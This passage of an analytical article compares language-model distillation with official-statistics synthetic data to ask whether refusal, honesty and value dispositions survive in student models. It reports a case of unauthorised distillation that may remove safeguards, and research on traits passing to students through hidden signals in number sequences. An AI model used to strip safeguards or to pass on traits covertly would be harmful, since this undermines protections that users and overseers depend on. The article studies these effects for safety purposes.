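# Which behavioral dispositions survive distillation through model-generated training data

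## Distillation and fully synthetic data: the two procedures compared

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the form considered here, the output is text, which the student is trained to reproduce. Students learn skills this way, such as solving mathematics problems. They may also acquire dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Examples include refusing some kinds of request, admitting ignorance, and siding with one person over another when their interests conflict. Developers train the teacher to have such dispositions, but it is not obvious which of them a student acquires from the teacher's text.

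Statisticians have worked on a similar problem since 1993. Some government agencies that hold confidential records about people and businesses publish artificial records instead, drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. Users need to know which features of the real population the artificial records preserve. That field has three decades of theory and practice, whereas most experiments on dispositions in distillation date from 2025 and 2026.

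### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts and responses, making those responses to those prompts more probable. Distillation through generated text is SFT on responses written by another model.

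In distillation, the developer picks prompts, samples the teacher's responses, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The prompts and remaining responses are called the transfer set. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a procedure close to the simplest version possible. It samples one teacher response to each of 200,000 mathematics prompts, removes unfinished and repetitive responses, and fine-tunes a small base model (one that has only been pretrained on general text) on the rest.

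Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller recipe in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. Their teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and their student was a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba. They gathered about 105,000 mathematics questions from public datasets, plus questions in programming, science and instruction-following, and sampled several answers to each. They discarded answers that were too long, repeated themselves, or lacked either a reasoning passage or a final answer. That left 435,000 responses, and a later round of teacher corrections added 12,700. The student's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 47.4 to 83.3 percent.

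Yan and colleagues designed one of their filters to remove a disposition. The teacher occasionally calls built-in tools to answer a question, and the filter deleted every response in which it did so. The transfer set therefore gives no indication that the teacher ever uses tools.

Why should copying sampled answers count as distillation, rather than as plain imitation of some good examples? Yan and colleagues follow an argument that Kim and Rush made in 2016. Write $p_T(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_S(y \mid x)$ for the student's probability. The aim is to bring the two distributions together, which means minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

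$$\sum_{y} p_T(y \mid x)\,\bigl[\log p_T(y \mid x) - \log p_S(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets depends only on the teacher, so it doesn't affect training. The remaining term is $-\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\log p_S(y \mid x)$, a sum over every response the teacher could give. This sum is infeasible to compute, so developers replace the whole distribution with a single sampled response $\hat{y}$. The sum then reduces to $-\log p_S(\hat{y} \mid x)$, which is the SFT loss.

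Sampling one response per prompt is harmless for common behavior but risky for rare behavior. Suppose a teacher declines a certain kind of prompt one time in twenty. Each prompt of that kind then has a 95 percent chance of being paired with a compliant answer. Thousands of such prompts will reproduce the one-in-twenty rate in the data, but if there are only two or three, the data probably contains no refusals. Kim and Rush searched for the teacher's most probable response instead of drawing a random one, which can leave out a minority behavior however many prompts there are.

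Sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most probable tokens, matters for the same reason. At a temperature of 0.6, gpt-oss-120b's answers clustered in a narrow band of high probability, while at 1.0 they included more unusual ones. Students trained on 50,000 mathematics answers scored 76.1 percent on the 2025 AIME when the answers were sampled at 1.0 and 71.9 percent when they were sampled at 0.6, even though the more varied data was harder to fit. This mathematics result makes it plausible that wider sampling also carries over more of a teacher's conduct, but Yan and colleagues did not test that.

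Another kind of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token instead of its text. This requires access to those probabilities and is harder when the two models divide text into different tokens. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) notes that learning from generated text has neither problem, so it works across architectures and with models available to outsiders only through a paid interface.

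Laboratories distill mainly to save time and money. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) calls training on a stronger teacher's responses common practice and cites AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, which was trained on data generated by DeepSeek-R1. Distillation can also be a first stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train models after pretraining, describes using filtered model-written examples as a fast way to get strong behavior before reinforcement learning begins.

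Competitors also distill models, with or without the developer's permission. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and added that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic gave no measurements to support this claim about which dispositions survive, and it has an interest in the answer.

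### How an agency makes synthetic data

When a statistical agency shares household survey data on income and health with outside researchers, removing names is not enough to protect respondents, because an unusual combination of age, occupation and town can identify someone. Agencies traditionally altered the records slightly before release. In a 1993 comment on an article in the *Journal of Official Statistics*, Donald Rubin suggested releasing records of simulated people instead.

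Rubin's idea grew out of multiple imputation, which fills in each missing survey value several times with draws from a model, so that the spread between versions shows how uncertain the filled-in values are. He proposed treating the answers of everyone the survey had not sampled as missing data. In the procedure Reiter describes in *Synthetic Data*, the agency draws a new sample from its list of the population, fills in the answers using models fitted to the original survey, and releases several datasets made this way. These datasets are called fully synthetic because they contain no real answers.

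Roderick Little proposed a milder version in the same issue. The agency keeps the people it surveyed and replaces only the values that are sensitive or could identify them, which gives partially synthetic data. Drechsler and Haensch (2024), in *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, date the first application to 1997, when the US Federal Reserve Board replaced monetary values that posed a disclosure risk in its Survey of Consumer Finances. Partially synthetic data can be close to fully synthetic. In a file that the Census Bureau first released in 2007, which links a survey of income and program participation to tax and Social Security records, almost all of the more than 600 variables are synthetic.

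Building the model is the hard part. For its synthetic Longitudinal Business Database, which covers the payroll and employment of every US establishment with paid employees, the Census Bureau broke the joint distribution of all variables into a chain, as Reiter explains:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_p) = f(x_1)\, f(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots f(x_p \mid x_1, \dots, x_{p-1})$$

It modeled the variables one at a time, each conditional on the ones before it. A language model generates text the same way, predicting each token from the tokens before it.

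The released file omits whatever the synthesis model omits. Jackson, Mitra and colleagues (2021) give a simple case in *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data*, where a model that includes every relationship between pairs of variables preserves those relationships and loses anything more complex. Suppose young people are unusually likely to be unemployed, but only in one region. That pattern involves age, region and employment together, so a model of pairs cannot reproduce it. The file will still have about the right number of unemployed young people overall and of unemployed people in that region. A refusal that occurs only when a request has two particular features is also a relationship among three variables.

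### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

*Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), a discussion paper from Statistics Netherlands, classes AI-generated data, including text from generative models, as a subcategory of fully synthetic data. A transfer set fits that description imperfectly because people often wrote the prompts and only the responses are artificial, which makes it closer to Little's partially synthetic data. But a model's behavior appears in its responses, all of which are generated.

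| Official statistics | Distillation |
|---|---|
| Confidential population | Teacher's behavior across all possible prompts |
| Synthesis model | Prompt selection, with sampling and filtering of responses |
| Released file | Transfer set |
| Analyst's result | Student's behavior |

The comparison is weakest in the second row, because an agency has to estimate its model from records and may get it wrong, while distillation uses the teacher's own responses and needs no such estimate. Omissions in distillation come from the developer's choice of prompts, the number of responses sampled and the filtering. The standard of success is still nearly the same for both procedures. Drechsler and Haensch describe the shared goal of synthetic data as getting approximately the same answer from an analysis of the artificial file as from the original, and statisticians have developed a concept of congeniality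 and several measures of utility to determine when that happens. The equivalent for distillation would be that any behavioral test gives about the same result on student and teacher.

Three features of language models have no good counterpart in the statistical case, and each changes what one should expect.

Because of its pretraining, a student may refuse or hedge like an assistant before it has trained on a single teacher response. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they pretrained their base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A resemblance between student and teacher is therefore weak evidence that the student learned the behavior from the teacher, unless someone measured the student beforehand. The student's starting point also affects learning.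 In experiments with 30 teachers and 6 student base models, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* that the strongest teacher's correct answer is not always the best training material for a given student.

To separate the teacher's influence from the student's own, Yan and colleagues took sentences written by the distilled student and compared how probable each was under the teacher and under the student before distillation. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if it was much more probable under the teacher, and to the student if it was much more probable under the student before distillation. Few sentences were attributed to the student. However, the training data covered the kind of problem used in the test. The balance is hard to predict in situations the training data doesn't cover, where the student's own influence could easily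 be the larger one.

A developer can go back to the teacher with further questions as often as the budget allows, whereas users of an agency's synthetic data have little or no access to the confidential records. Reiter describes servers that check a user's result against the real data, but warns that every such answer leaks some information about real people. In distillation, Yan and colleagues gave their partly trained student 50,000 questions, picked out 15,000 answers that had run on too long, cut each one at a random point in its second half and had the teacher finish it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that train the student on its own attempts under the teacher's supervision, including one that looks for prompts on which teacher and student disagree. A developer can therefore repair a gap in a transfer set, provided somebody knows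 it is there. That condition is hard to meet for rare situations, since a developer who has not thought of a situation will not write prompts for it.

The student also responds to prompts unlike any in the transfer set. An analyst can see that a released file has no health column and therefore can't be used to compute anything about health. But a student trained on mathematics, code and science will still answer a question about mixing medications, so the gap in its training data isn't visible. Its answer may draw on pretraining, earlier fine-tuning, or some extension of what it learned from the teacher. The student can also extend what it learned in surprising ways. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports students that acquired a teacher's traits from sequences of numbers alone, when student and teacher had the same or behaviorally matched base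 models.

### Dispositions as rates

To test any of this, a disposition has to be something one can count. For a model $M$, a kind of behavior $B$ and a kind of situation $C$, let

$$r_M(B \mid C) = \text{the share of } M\text{'s responses that show } B \text{ when the prompts come from } C$$

An experimenter estimates the rate of a behavior by running many test prompts of kind $C$ and counting how often the behavior occurs. The condition matters as much as the rate. If a teacher refuses 90 percent of requests for help with poisons and 2 percent of other chemistry questions, a student that refuses 90 percent of both has acquired a cruder disposition, which matches the teacher's only on poisons.

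*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses this measure. The researchers planted dispositions in teachers, trained students on the teachers' responses, and measured how often each disposition appeared on relevant prompts and on control prompts. They kept the version of each student whose rate was within one standard error of the target (usually the teacher's own rate) on relevant prompts and below 1.5 percent on control prompts. Because they selected for a match, the match is weak evidence of how faithfully dispositions transfer in general. Some teachers followed an instruction that the researchers left out of the training data, so their students trained only on the bare prompts and the responses.

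Three kinds of disposition are of most interest here because they may appear only weakly in ordinary training data. The first is refusal in a rare context, meaning one that makes up a very small share of the transfer set or is absent from it. For example, a teacher model might help with all chemistry homework but refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. If one prompt in 10,000 is a request of that kind, a transfer set the size of Yan and colleagues' would contain about 45 of them. If the rate is one in a million, it would probably contain none.

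Honesty is less tied to a topic, since questions that a model cannot answer can arise in any subject. When asked for the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century engineer, an honest teacher model responds with "I don't know", while another model would make up a date. But many public reasoning datasets are filtered for correct answers, which removes admissions of ignorance.

Some values show only in edge cases. A teacher may give weight both to a user's wishes and to the interests of people outside the conversation, and in most requests both favor the same answer. They conflict when, say, a user asks for help keeping a serious diagnosis from an elderly parent. Two teachers that rank these considerations differently could write almost identical answers to 100,000 everyday prompts, and a student trained on those answers would have little visible evidence of which teacher wrote them.

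On the statistical view, a student should not acquire a disposition that the transfer set does not express, and should instead behave as its pretraining left it. The number-sequence result suggests that this view is incomplete. The question is therefore whether training on a transfer set that rarely or never expresses a teacher's disposition still moves the student's rate of showing it toward the teacher's and, if so, what transmitted the disposition.

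## What statistical theory says a synthetic dataset can preserve

A synthetic dataset can give exactly the right answer to one question and a badly wrong answer to another. The theory of which answers survive comes from multiple imputation, where one agency fills in missing values and other researchers analyze the completed file. The two may make different assumptions about the population. *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input* (Meng, 1994) named this mismatch uncongeniality. An analysis is congenial to the agency's model, roughly, if both rest on the same assumptions, and uncongenial if it can't be derived from that model.

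### Congeniality

Xie and Meng (2017), in *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective*, state the definition formally. Let $Z_{obs}$ be the values the agency has, $Z_{mis}$ the values it must generate, and $Z$ the complete dataset. An analyst wants to know some quantity $\theta$, such as a mean, and has a procedure that turns a complete dataset into an estimate $\hat\theta(Z)$ with variance $U(Z)$. The agency's model $I$ is congenial to this procedure if some Bayesian model $A$ satisfies both of these conditions:

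$$\hat\theta(Z) = E_A(\theta \mid Z), \qquad U(Z) = V_A(\theta \mid Z)$$

$$P_I(Z_{mis} \mid Z_{obs}) = P_A(Z_{mis} \mid Z_{obs})$$

The analyst's procedure has to give the same results as a Bayesian analysis under $A$, and $A$ has to predict the missing values exactly as the agency's model does.

Congeniality therefore depends on the analysis as well as the data. In an example from Xie and Meng, an agency and an analyst both assume a normal distribution with variance 1. The agency's model is congenial to the analyst's sample mean but not to the sample median, because the median is the natural estimate under a different distribution. No synthetic file is congenial to every analysis, and Drechsler and Haensch consider full congeniality a hopeless goal in practice because nobody can foresee all the analyses.

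In practice, leaving a relevant variable out of the model that generates the data does more harm than including an irrelevant one. Suppose an agency generates incomes from age, education and a third variable that has nothing to do with income. The fitted effect of the third variable will be close to zero, so it adds a little noise to the synthetic incomes but no bias. If the agency instead leaves out education, the synthetic incomes of graduates and non-graduates of the same age come from the same distribution, and an analyst who compares the two groups will find a gap that is too small or no gap.

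This is why a generating model richer than the analysis is usually safe and a poorer one is not. Murray (2018), in *Multiple Imputation*, describes the same asymmetry in terms of confidence intervals. If the agency's model allows for more relationships than the analyst's, a 95 percent interval will contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, provided that ignoring relevant data could not improve the analyst's estimator. This is not guaranteed if the agency's model allows for fewer relationships. The result also assumes that the agency's model can represent the truth, which is more likely with a rich model but not certain. Drechsler and Haensch note that the standard advice is to condition on every other variable, with interactions and squared terms, but that conventional models with so many terms often cannot be fitted.

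In distillation, the analysis is a behavioral test. A relationship can be lost because the transfer set lacks it or because the student fails to learn it from the transfer set. The theory applies to the student just as it applies to an agency's model, because the student is also a model fitted to data and its responses to test prompts are draws from that model.

### A refusal that depends on two features

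Suppose a teacher model refuses 90 percent of prompts that have both a sensitive topic and a sign of bad intent, and 2 percent of all others. It almost always answers a question about dangerous doses of a medicine, or an angry message about a housemate, but it usually refuses a message that combines them. Each feature occurs independently in 10 percent of prompts, so 1 percent have both.

The teacher's overall refusal rate is $0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 2.88$ percent. Among prompts on a sensitive topic, one in ten also shows bad intent, so the refusal rate is $0.1 \times 0.90 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 10.8$ percent. By symmetry, the rate is the same among prompts that show bad intent.

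Now fit a linear model that gives each feature its own effect but has no term for the combination. Let $s$ equal 1 if the topic is sensitive and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ do the same for bad intent. Least squares gives

$$\hat r(s, d) = 0.0112 + 0.088\,s + 0.088\,d$$

Each coefficient is the refusal rate with the feature, 10.8 percent, minus the rate without it, 2 percent. The constant brings the overall rate to 2.88 percent.

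| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Teacher refuses | Linear model gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 1% | 90% | 18.7% |
| Exactly one feature | 18% | 2% | 9.9% |
| Neither feature | 81% | 2% | 1.1% |
| All prompts | 100% | 2.88% | 2.88% |

The linear model reproduces the overall refusal rate and the refusal rate for each feature exactly, but it loses most of the refusals the teacher was trained to give. In 20,000 prompts, about 200 have both features. The teacher refuses 180 of them, and a student that followed the linear model would refuse 37. The student would also refuse about 357 of the 3,600 prompts with exactly one feature, where the teacher refuses 72. The missing term therefore causes under-refusal on prompts with both features and over-refusal on prompts with only one. Someone who looked only at the over-refusal might conclude that the student had become more cautious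 than its teacher.

The exact numbers depend on the form of the model. A logistic model, which adds up effects on the log-odds scale, would match the same overall and single-feature rates but give about 36 percent where both features occur and 8 percent where only one does, which is better than the linear model but still far from 90 and 2. Changing the mix of prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because without the interaction, improving the fit in the rare context worsens it elsewhere. If the transfer set had equal numbers of all four combinations, the linear model would give 68 percent for prompts with both features, but 24 percent for prompts with only one and an impossible minus 20 percent for prompts with neither.

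### What the variance rule covers

Suppose an agency follows Rubin's proposal and releases $m$ synthetic datasets. The user runs the same analysis on each and obtains an estimate $q_i$ from dataset $i$, along with the usual textbook estimate $u_i$ of its variance. Three summaries follow:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(q_i - \bar q)^2, \qquad u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

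The final estimate is the average $\bar q$. Its variance, for fully synthetic data, is

$$T = \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) b - u$$

Here $b$ is the variance between datasets and $u$ is the average variance within a dataset. The corresponding rule for gaps in a real survey adds $u$, but this one subtracts it because each fully synthetic dataset is a new sample of simulated people. The estimates therefore differ between datasets for two reasons. The agency draws slightly different model parameters for each dataset, which reflects the uncertainty left by the original survey, and each dataset is also a finite sample with its own noise. The variance $b$ includes both, and subtracting $u$ removes the noise from the finite samples. The extra $b/m$ accounts for the agency releasing only $m$ datasets. Because $b$ is a rough estimate when $m$ is small, $T$ can be negative. Drechsler and Haensch list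 recommendations of between 10 and 40 datasets, and some illustrations use 100.

All of this assumes that the agency's model is correct. If the model lacks an interaction, all $m$ datasets lack it too. Their estimates then cluster around a wrong value, and more datasets would make a user more confident in it. In the refusal example, suppose the agency fitted the linear model to 20,000 original records and released a very large number of synthetic datasets. A user estimating the refusal rate for prompts with both features would get a 95 percent interval of roughly 17.7 to 19.7 percent, although the true rate is 90 percent.

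Xie and Meng derived a simple safeguard against uncongeniality: double the variance. That would widen the interval to about 17.3 to 20.1 percent, but it doesn't help here because their guarantee requires the agency's model to be approximately valid, and this one is not. Bias of this kind appears to be the more common problem in practice. Murray quotes Reiter's experience that intervals with very poor coverage come more often from biased estimates than from a faulty variance formula, and reports a partly similar experience.

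Suppose a developer trains five students on five transfer sets sampled from the same teacher. Close agreement among the students would show that sampling noise was small, but all five could still have missed the teacher's rule in the same way.

### Flexible students and regularization

The linear example understates what language models can learn in this respect, because a neural network can represent interactions between features as well as their separate effects. It can easily represent "refuse if both features are present", and may well learn this rule from 200 examples in the transfer set, about 180 of them refusals. Agencies also looked for methods that could capture interactions. In 2005 Reiter suggested generating data with classification and regression trees, which split records into ever smaller groups and can find interactions that nobody specified.

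But flexible models will fit random quirks of their training data unless they are regularized, which means using methods that favor simpler fits. Turner and colleagues warn that a model chosen for simplicity may not keep the properties that a particular analysis needs. They conclude that nobody can guarantee in advance that data from a machine-learning model will give valid results for every analysis.

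The refusal example shows why rare combinations are especially exposed. Add the missing interaction to the linear model, and then add a ridge penalty, which charges the model for large coefficients. How much a coefficient shrinks depends on how much its feature varies in the data. If each feature is measured from its average, its variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, while the variance of the product of the two is only $0.09^2 = 0.0081$. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the fit multiplies each coefficient by

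$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{variance} + \lambda}$$

A penalty of $\lambda = 0.0081$ therefore halves the interaction but reduces the single-feature effects by only about 8 percent. The refusal rate falls from 90 to 53 percent for prompts with both features and rises from 2 to 5.4 percent for prompts with exactly one. The penalty moves the model partway toward the version without the interaction, even though the model could express the teacher's rule perfectly.

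Evidence that this happens in real generative models comes from tables rather than text. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) simulated medical records with five variables, such as age, therapy and death, and generated synthetic versions with both conventional statistical models and deep neural networks. Treating the synthetic records as real produced far too many false positives. A known correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 + n_{syn}/n}$, where $n_{syn}$ and $n$ are the numbers of synthetic and original records, but it was not enough for the neural networks. Decruyenaere and colleagues attribute this partly to regularization, which developers tune for good overall prediction rather than accuracy in any one estimate, and they argue that relationships among many variables are the most vulnerable.

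The 53 percent is only an illustration, because no single ridge penalty describes how a language model learns. A ridge penalty also pulls coefficients toward zero, whereas a short fine-tuning run leaves a student close to its earlier behavior. An incomplete fit could therefore leave refusals in place if the student already tended to refuse such prompts, but it would look like a loss of the teacher's disposition if the student tended to comply.

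### Scarcity and repeated generation

The rare context in this example is still well represented, with about 200 of the 20,000 prompts. Under the linear model, collecting 2 million prompts would raise that number to 20,000 but leave the estimate at 18.7 percent. More data does solve the separate problem of having too few prompts from a context.

Suppose a context makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts and the developer draws 20,000 at random. The expected number of examples is two, but the probability of getting none is

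$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

If the teacher refuses 90 percent of such prompts, the probability that the transfer set contains no refusal in that context is somewhat higher, about 16.5 percent. A developer would need about 46,000 prompts for a 99 percent chance of at least one example, and one example may not be enough to teach a student anything.

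Scarcity gets worse when each model learns from the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse. It starts with an idealized case in which every model fits its training data perfectly, so the only source of error is the finite sample. Any event with a probability below $1/M$ has an expected count of less than one in a sample of size $M$. If a sample misses the event, the next model gives it probability zero, and it never returns. The tails of the distribution disappear first, and eventually only one outcome is left. If each generation produces a new set of 20,000 examples, the chance that the context above has been lost is 13.5 percent after one generation and about 54 percent after five.

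Real models add two further errors, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to the limited range of functions a model can express and to the learning procedure. Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Each generation wrote continuations of passages from the original dataset, and the next generation trained on those. With no original text in the training data, later models predicted real text less well and produced more and more sequences that the first model considered highly probable. The degradation was minor in runs that kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round. Those runs also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so the decoding method probably removed some unusual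 text by itself.

Later work made collapse look much less inevitable. Two groups found that test error can stay bounded if developers add synthetic data to the original real data instead of replacing it, according to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that accumulating real data mitigates the problem. However, it describes collapse as inevitable on purely synthetic data and states that even a small share of synthetic data can start it. How much real data is enough remains unsettled. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive new guarantees on the minimum rate of human data because an earlier bound can become meaningless when the number of possible outcomes is very large.

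Ordinary distillation is a single generation, so the results about the long run do not apply to it directly. The developer can also sample the original teacher again, which is the counterpart to keeping real data. However, the first step, in which a finite sample misses rare events, also occurs in distillation.

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and used a method from educational testing to estimate its mastery of separate skills on grade-school mathematics problems. Several skills that were already strong improved, including handling data and money, while algebra and scheduling, which were weak, became weaker. An overall accuracy score can hide such changes because it combines the gains and losses into one number. The study measured skills rather than dispositions, and its mastery scores are estimates from a model.

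### General and specific utility

Statisticians make the same distinction when they check a synthetic file. General utility is how closely the file resembles the original overall, and specific utility is how closely the results of a particular analysis match between the two.

A popular measure of general utility is the propensity score mean squared error, or pMSE. The idea is that if the synthetic data is good, it should be hard to tell which records are synthetic. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2017), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, set out the procedure. Stack the original and synthetic records into one table and label each record by its source. Fit a model that predicts the label from the other columns, which gives every record $i$ a probability $\hat p_i$ of being synthetic. Then compute

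$$\text{pMSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - c)^2$$

where $N$ is the total number of records and $c$ is the share that is synthetic, usually one half. If the model cannot separate the sources, every $\hat p_i$ is close to $c$ and the pMSE is close to zero. If it separates them perfectly, the pMSE is 0.25.

Even a correct synthesis will have a pMSE above zero, because random samples differ. For a logistic model with $k$ coefficients and equal numbers of original and synthetic records, Snoke and colleagues showed that the expected pMSE under correct synthesis is $(k-1)/(8N)$. Dividing the observed pMSE by this value gives a ratio that should be about 1 if the synthesis is correct. In their simulation with ten correlated variables, correct synthesis gave ratios very close to 1. Synthesis that ignored the correlations gave a ratio of about 21 when the correlations were only 0.1, and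 158 when they were 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the model used to predict the label. Snoke and colleagues took 8,721 records from the Scottish Health Survey and deliberately made a bad synthetic version by sampling each variable separately, which destroys every relationship between variables. A logistic model that considered one variable at a time gave this version a ratio of 1.30, barely worse than the 1.15 and 1.19 for two serious attempts at synthesis. When the model included interactions between pairs of variables, the ratio for the bad version rose to 18.5.

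Comparing columns in pairs would miss the error in the refusal example. Suppose the file has three columns, which record whether the topic is sensitive, whether there is a sign of bad intent, and whether the response is a refusal. The linear model preserves the overall refusal rate and both single-feature rates exactly, so every two-column table is correct. A logistic pMSE model with all pairwise interactions would therefore find nothing beyond sampling noise. Only a model that includes the three-way interaction would detect a difference. Its pMSE would be about 0.0028, which is small on a scale up to 0.25, but with 20,000 records from each source it is more than a hundred times the value expected under correct synthesis.

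Researchers commonly check a synthetic dataset by comparing all pairs of variables. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a check supports only the analyses it covers. In a few cases, mathematicians can extend the assurance to other analyses. For example, they can use errors in simple tables to bound the loss of a logistic regression. This is hard for more complex analyses, and Turner and colleagues describe how to derive specific utility from general utility as an open question.

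For language models, the usual measure of overall resemblance is average loss on held-out text. Its excess over the lowest achievable value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, averaged over prompts. In the refusal example, the divergence between the teacher's decision and the linear model's is 1.20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for prompts with both features, 0.05 for prompts with exactly one, and 0.003 for prompts with neither. Weighted by frequency, the average is about 0.023 nats. If the responses were otherwise identical and 300 tokens long, that would be less than 0.0001 nats per token, too small to notice on a loss curve.

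A low average divergence constrains rare contexts only weakly. Divergence is never negative, so the divergence in a context with frequency $w$ is at most the average divided by $w$. For a context that makes up half of all prompts, an average of 0.023 means a divergence of at most 0.046. At a frequency of 1 percent the limit is 2.3, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 230, which rules out almost nothing. If the average were exactly zero, which never happens with real students, every specific result would carry over for every context that occurs at all.

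Specific tests can also mislead when they resemble the models that generated the data. Snoke and colleagues generated synthetic versions of 40,857 household records from Edinburgh in the 1901 census. One method assumed normal distributions and produced impossible values, such as negative numbers of rooms. Yet on two regressions that closely resembled its generating models, its typical confidence interval overlapped with the original by 82 and 87 percent, compared with 32 and 45 percent for a tree-based method that scored best on general utility. On a third regression, which the generating models did not closely match, the tree-based method had the higher overlap, 68 percent against 57. A student could likewise do well on a refusal test whose prompts resemble its transfer set and badly on differently worded requests of the same kind.

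Privacy limits how accurate synthetic data can be. Kulynych and colleagues explain that someone with accurate answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct most people's confidential values, and that the number of questions needed is only proportional to the number of people. A synthetic dataset that protects privacy must therefore be inaccurate for some analyses. This limit does not apply to distillation in the same way, because a developer who distills its own teacher has no comparable reason to keep the student from accurately reproducing the teacher's behavior.

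The developer is also better placed to use specific tests. An agency releases synthetic data largely because it doesn't know every analysis its users will want. A developer who knows which dispositions matter can run the same test on teacher and student and compare the rates. In the refusal example, 200 prompts with both features would be more than enough to distinguish a rate of 90 percent from one of 18.7 percent. A random sample of 200 ordinary prompts would contain only about two prompts with both features.

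## What statistical agencies found when they compared synthetic with confidential data

Statistical theory predicts that a synthetic file will keep only the relationships in the model that generated it. An agency holds both the synthetic and the confidential files, so it can test this prediction by running the same analysis on each. Few agencies have published such comparisons. The broadest one covers US Census Bureau earnings data and is detailed enough to connect many of the errors to particular modeling choices.

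### Earnings records: the SIPP Synthetic Beta

Stanley and Totty (2024), in *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*, computed more than 500 statistics on the confidential and synthetic versions of the linked survey, tax and Social Security records described earlier. The synthetic version is called the SIPP Synthetic Beta, after the Survey of Income and Program Participation. The confidential file covers about 783,000 people. Every value in version 7 of the synthetic file, from 2018, is artificial.

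The Bureau generated the file one variable at a time. For each variable, staff fitted a model to the confidential records, such as a linear regression for an amount or a logistic regression for a yes-or-no answer. They then drew a new value for every record, using the synthetic values already drawn for earlier variables as inputs. They ran the whole sequence four times to produce four files. Two of the Bureau's choices mattered a great deal. It modeled the level of a person's earnings in each period rather than the change from one year to the next, and it left the administrative date of birth out of the model for education.

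Stanley and Totty, who both work at the Bureau, focused on earnings. They compared descriptive statistics, such as averages for men and women, and then reran well-known regressions from labor economics. The median error was 8 percent for the descriptive statistics and 24 percent for the regressions. Their companion chapter, *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, attributes much of the difference to one study of disability insurance, without which the median regression error falls to 12 percent.

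They also checked whether a researcher would draw the same conclusion from both files. The sign matched for 79 percent of the 94 regression estimates, and both sign and statistical significance matched for 59 (63 percent). Another 31 estimates (33 percent) were significant in the confidential data but not in the synthetic data. Two were significant only in the synthetic data, and two were significant in both but with opposite signs.

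Relationships therefore disappeared much more often than they reversed. This is partly because the synthetic confidence intervals were about twice as wide, which can make a result insignificant even if the estimate hasn't moved. But 13 of the 31 lost relationships also changed sign. If nothing had remained of the 31, about half would have changed sign by chance, so many of them had probably almost vanished.

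The low number of spurious relationships is weaker evidence, because Stanley and Totty deliberately chose relationships that economists expect to find. Few of these were absent from the confidential data, so we can learn little from the results about how often synthesis creates a false relationship.

As expected from the theory, wider intervals did not make up for omissions in the model. Even at twice the width, the synthetic interval contained the confidential estimate only 35 percent of the time.

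### Which results survived, and why

Median earnings were almost identical in the two files, overall and within every demographic group. Mean earnings were slightly higher in the synthetic file, with the largest gap for highly educated people. Stanley and Totty attribute the difference to outliers. Synthesis tends to alter extreme values, partly on purpose because they could identify someone, and these values affect the mean much more than the median.

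Small monthly errors could also add up over a year. In a typical month, the share of people with positive survey earnings differed by about 1 percentage point between the files. Over a full year, in the sample used for most analyses, the share was 68 percent in the confidential file and 75 percent in the synthetic one. Stanley and Totty infer that adding up the months caused the larger gap. A person counts as having no earnings in a year only if all twelve months are zero, so one wrongly positive month changes the classification.

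Regressions on variables that the Bureau had modeled together usually held up. The table shows some of the main results.

| Quantity estimated | Confidential file | Synthetic file |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings with an advanced degree, compared with no high school diploma | 328% | 453% |
| Return to a year of schooling, ordinary regression | 11–13% | 13–16% |
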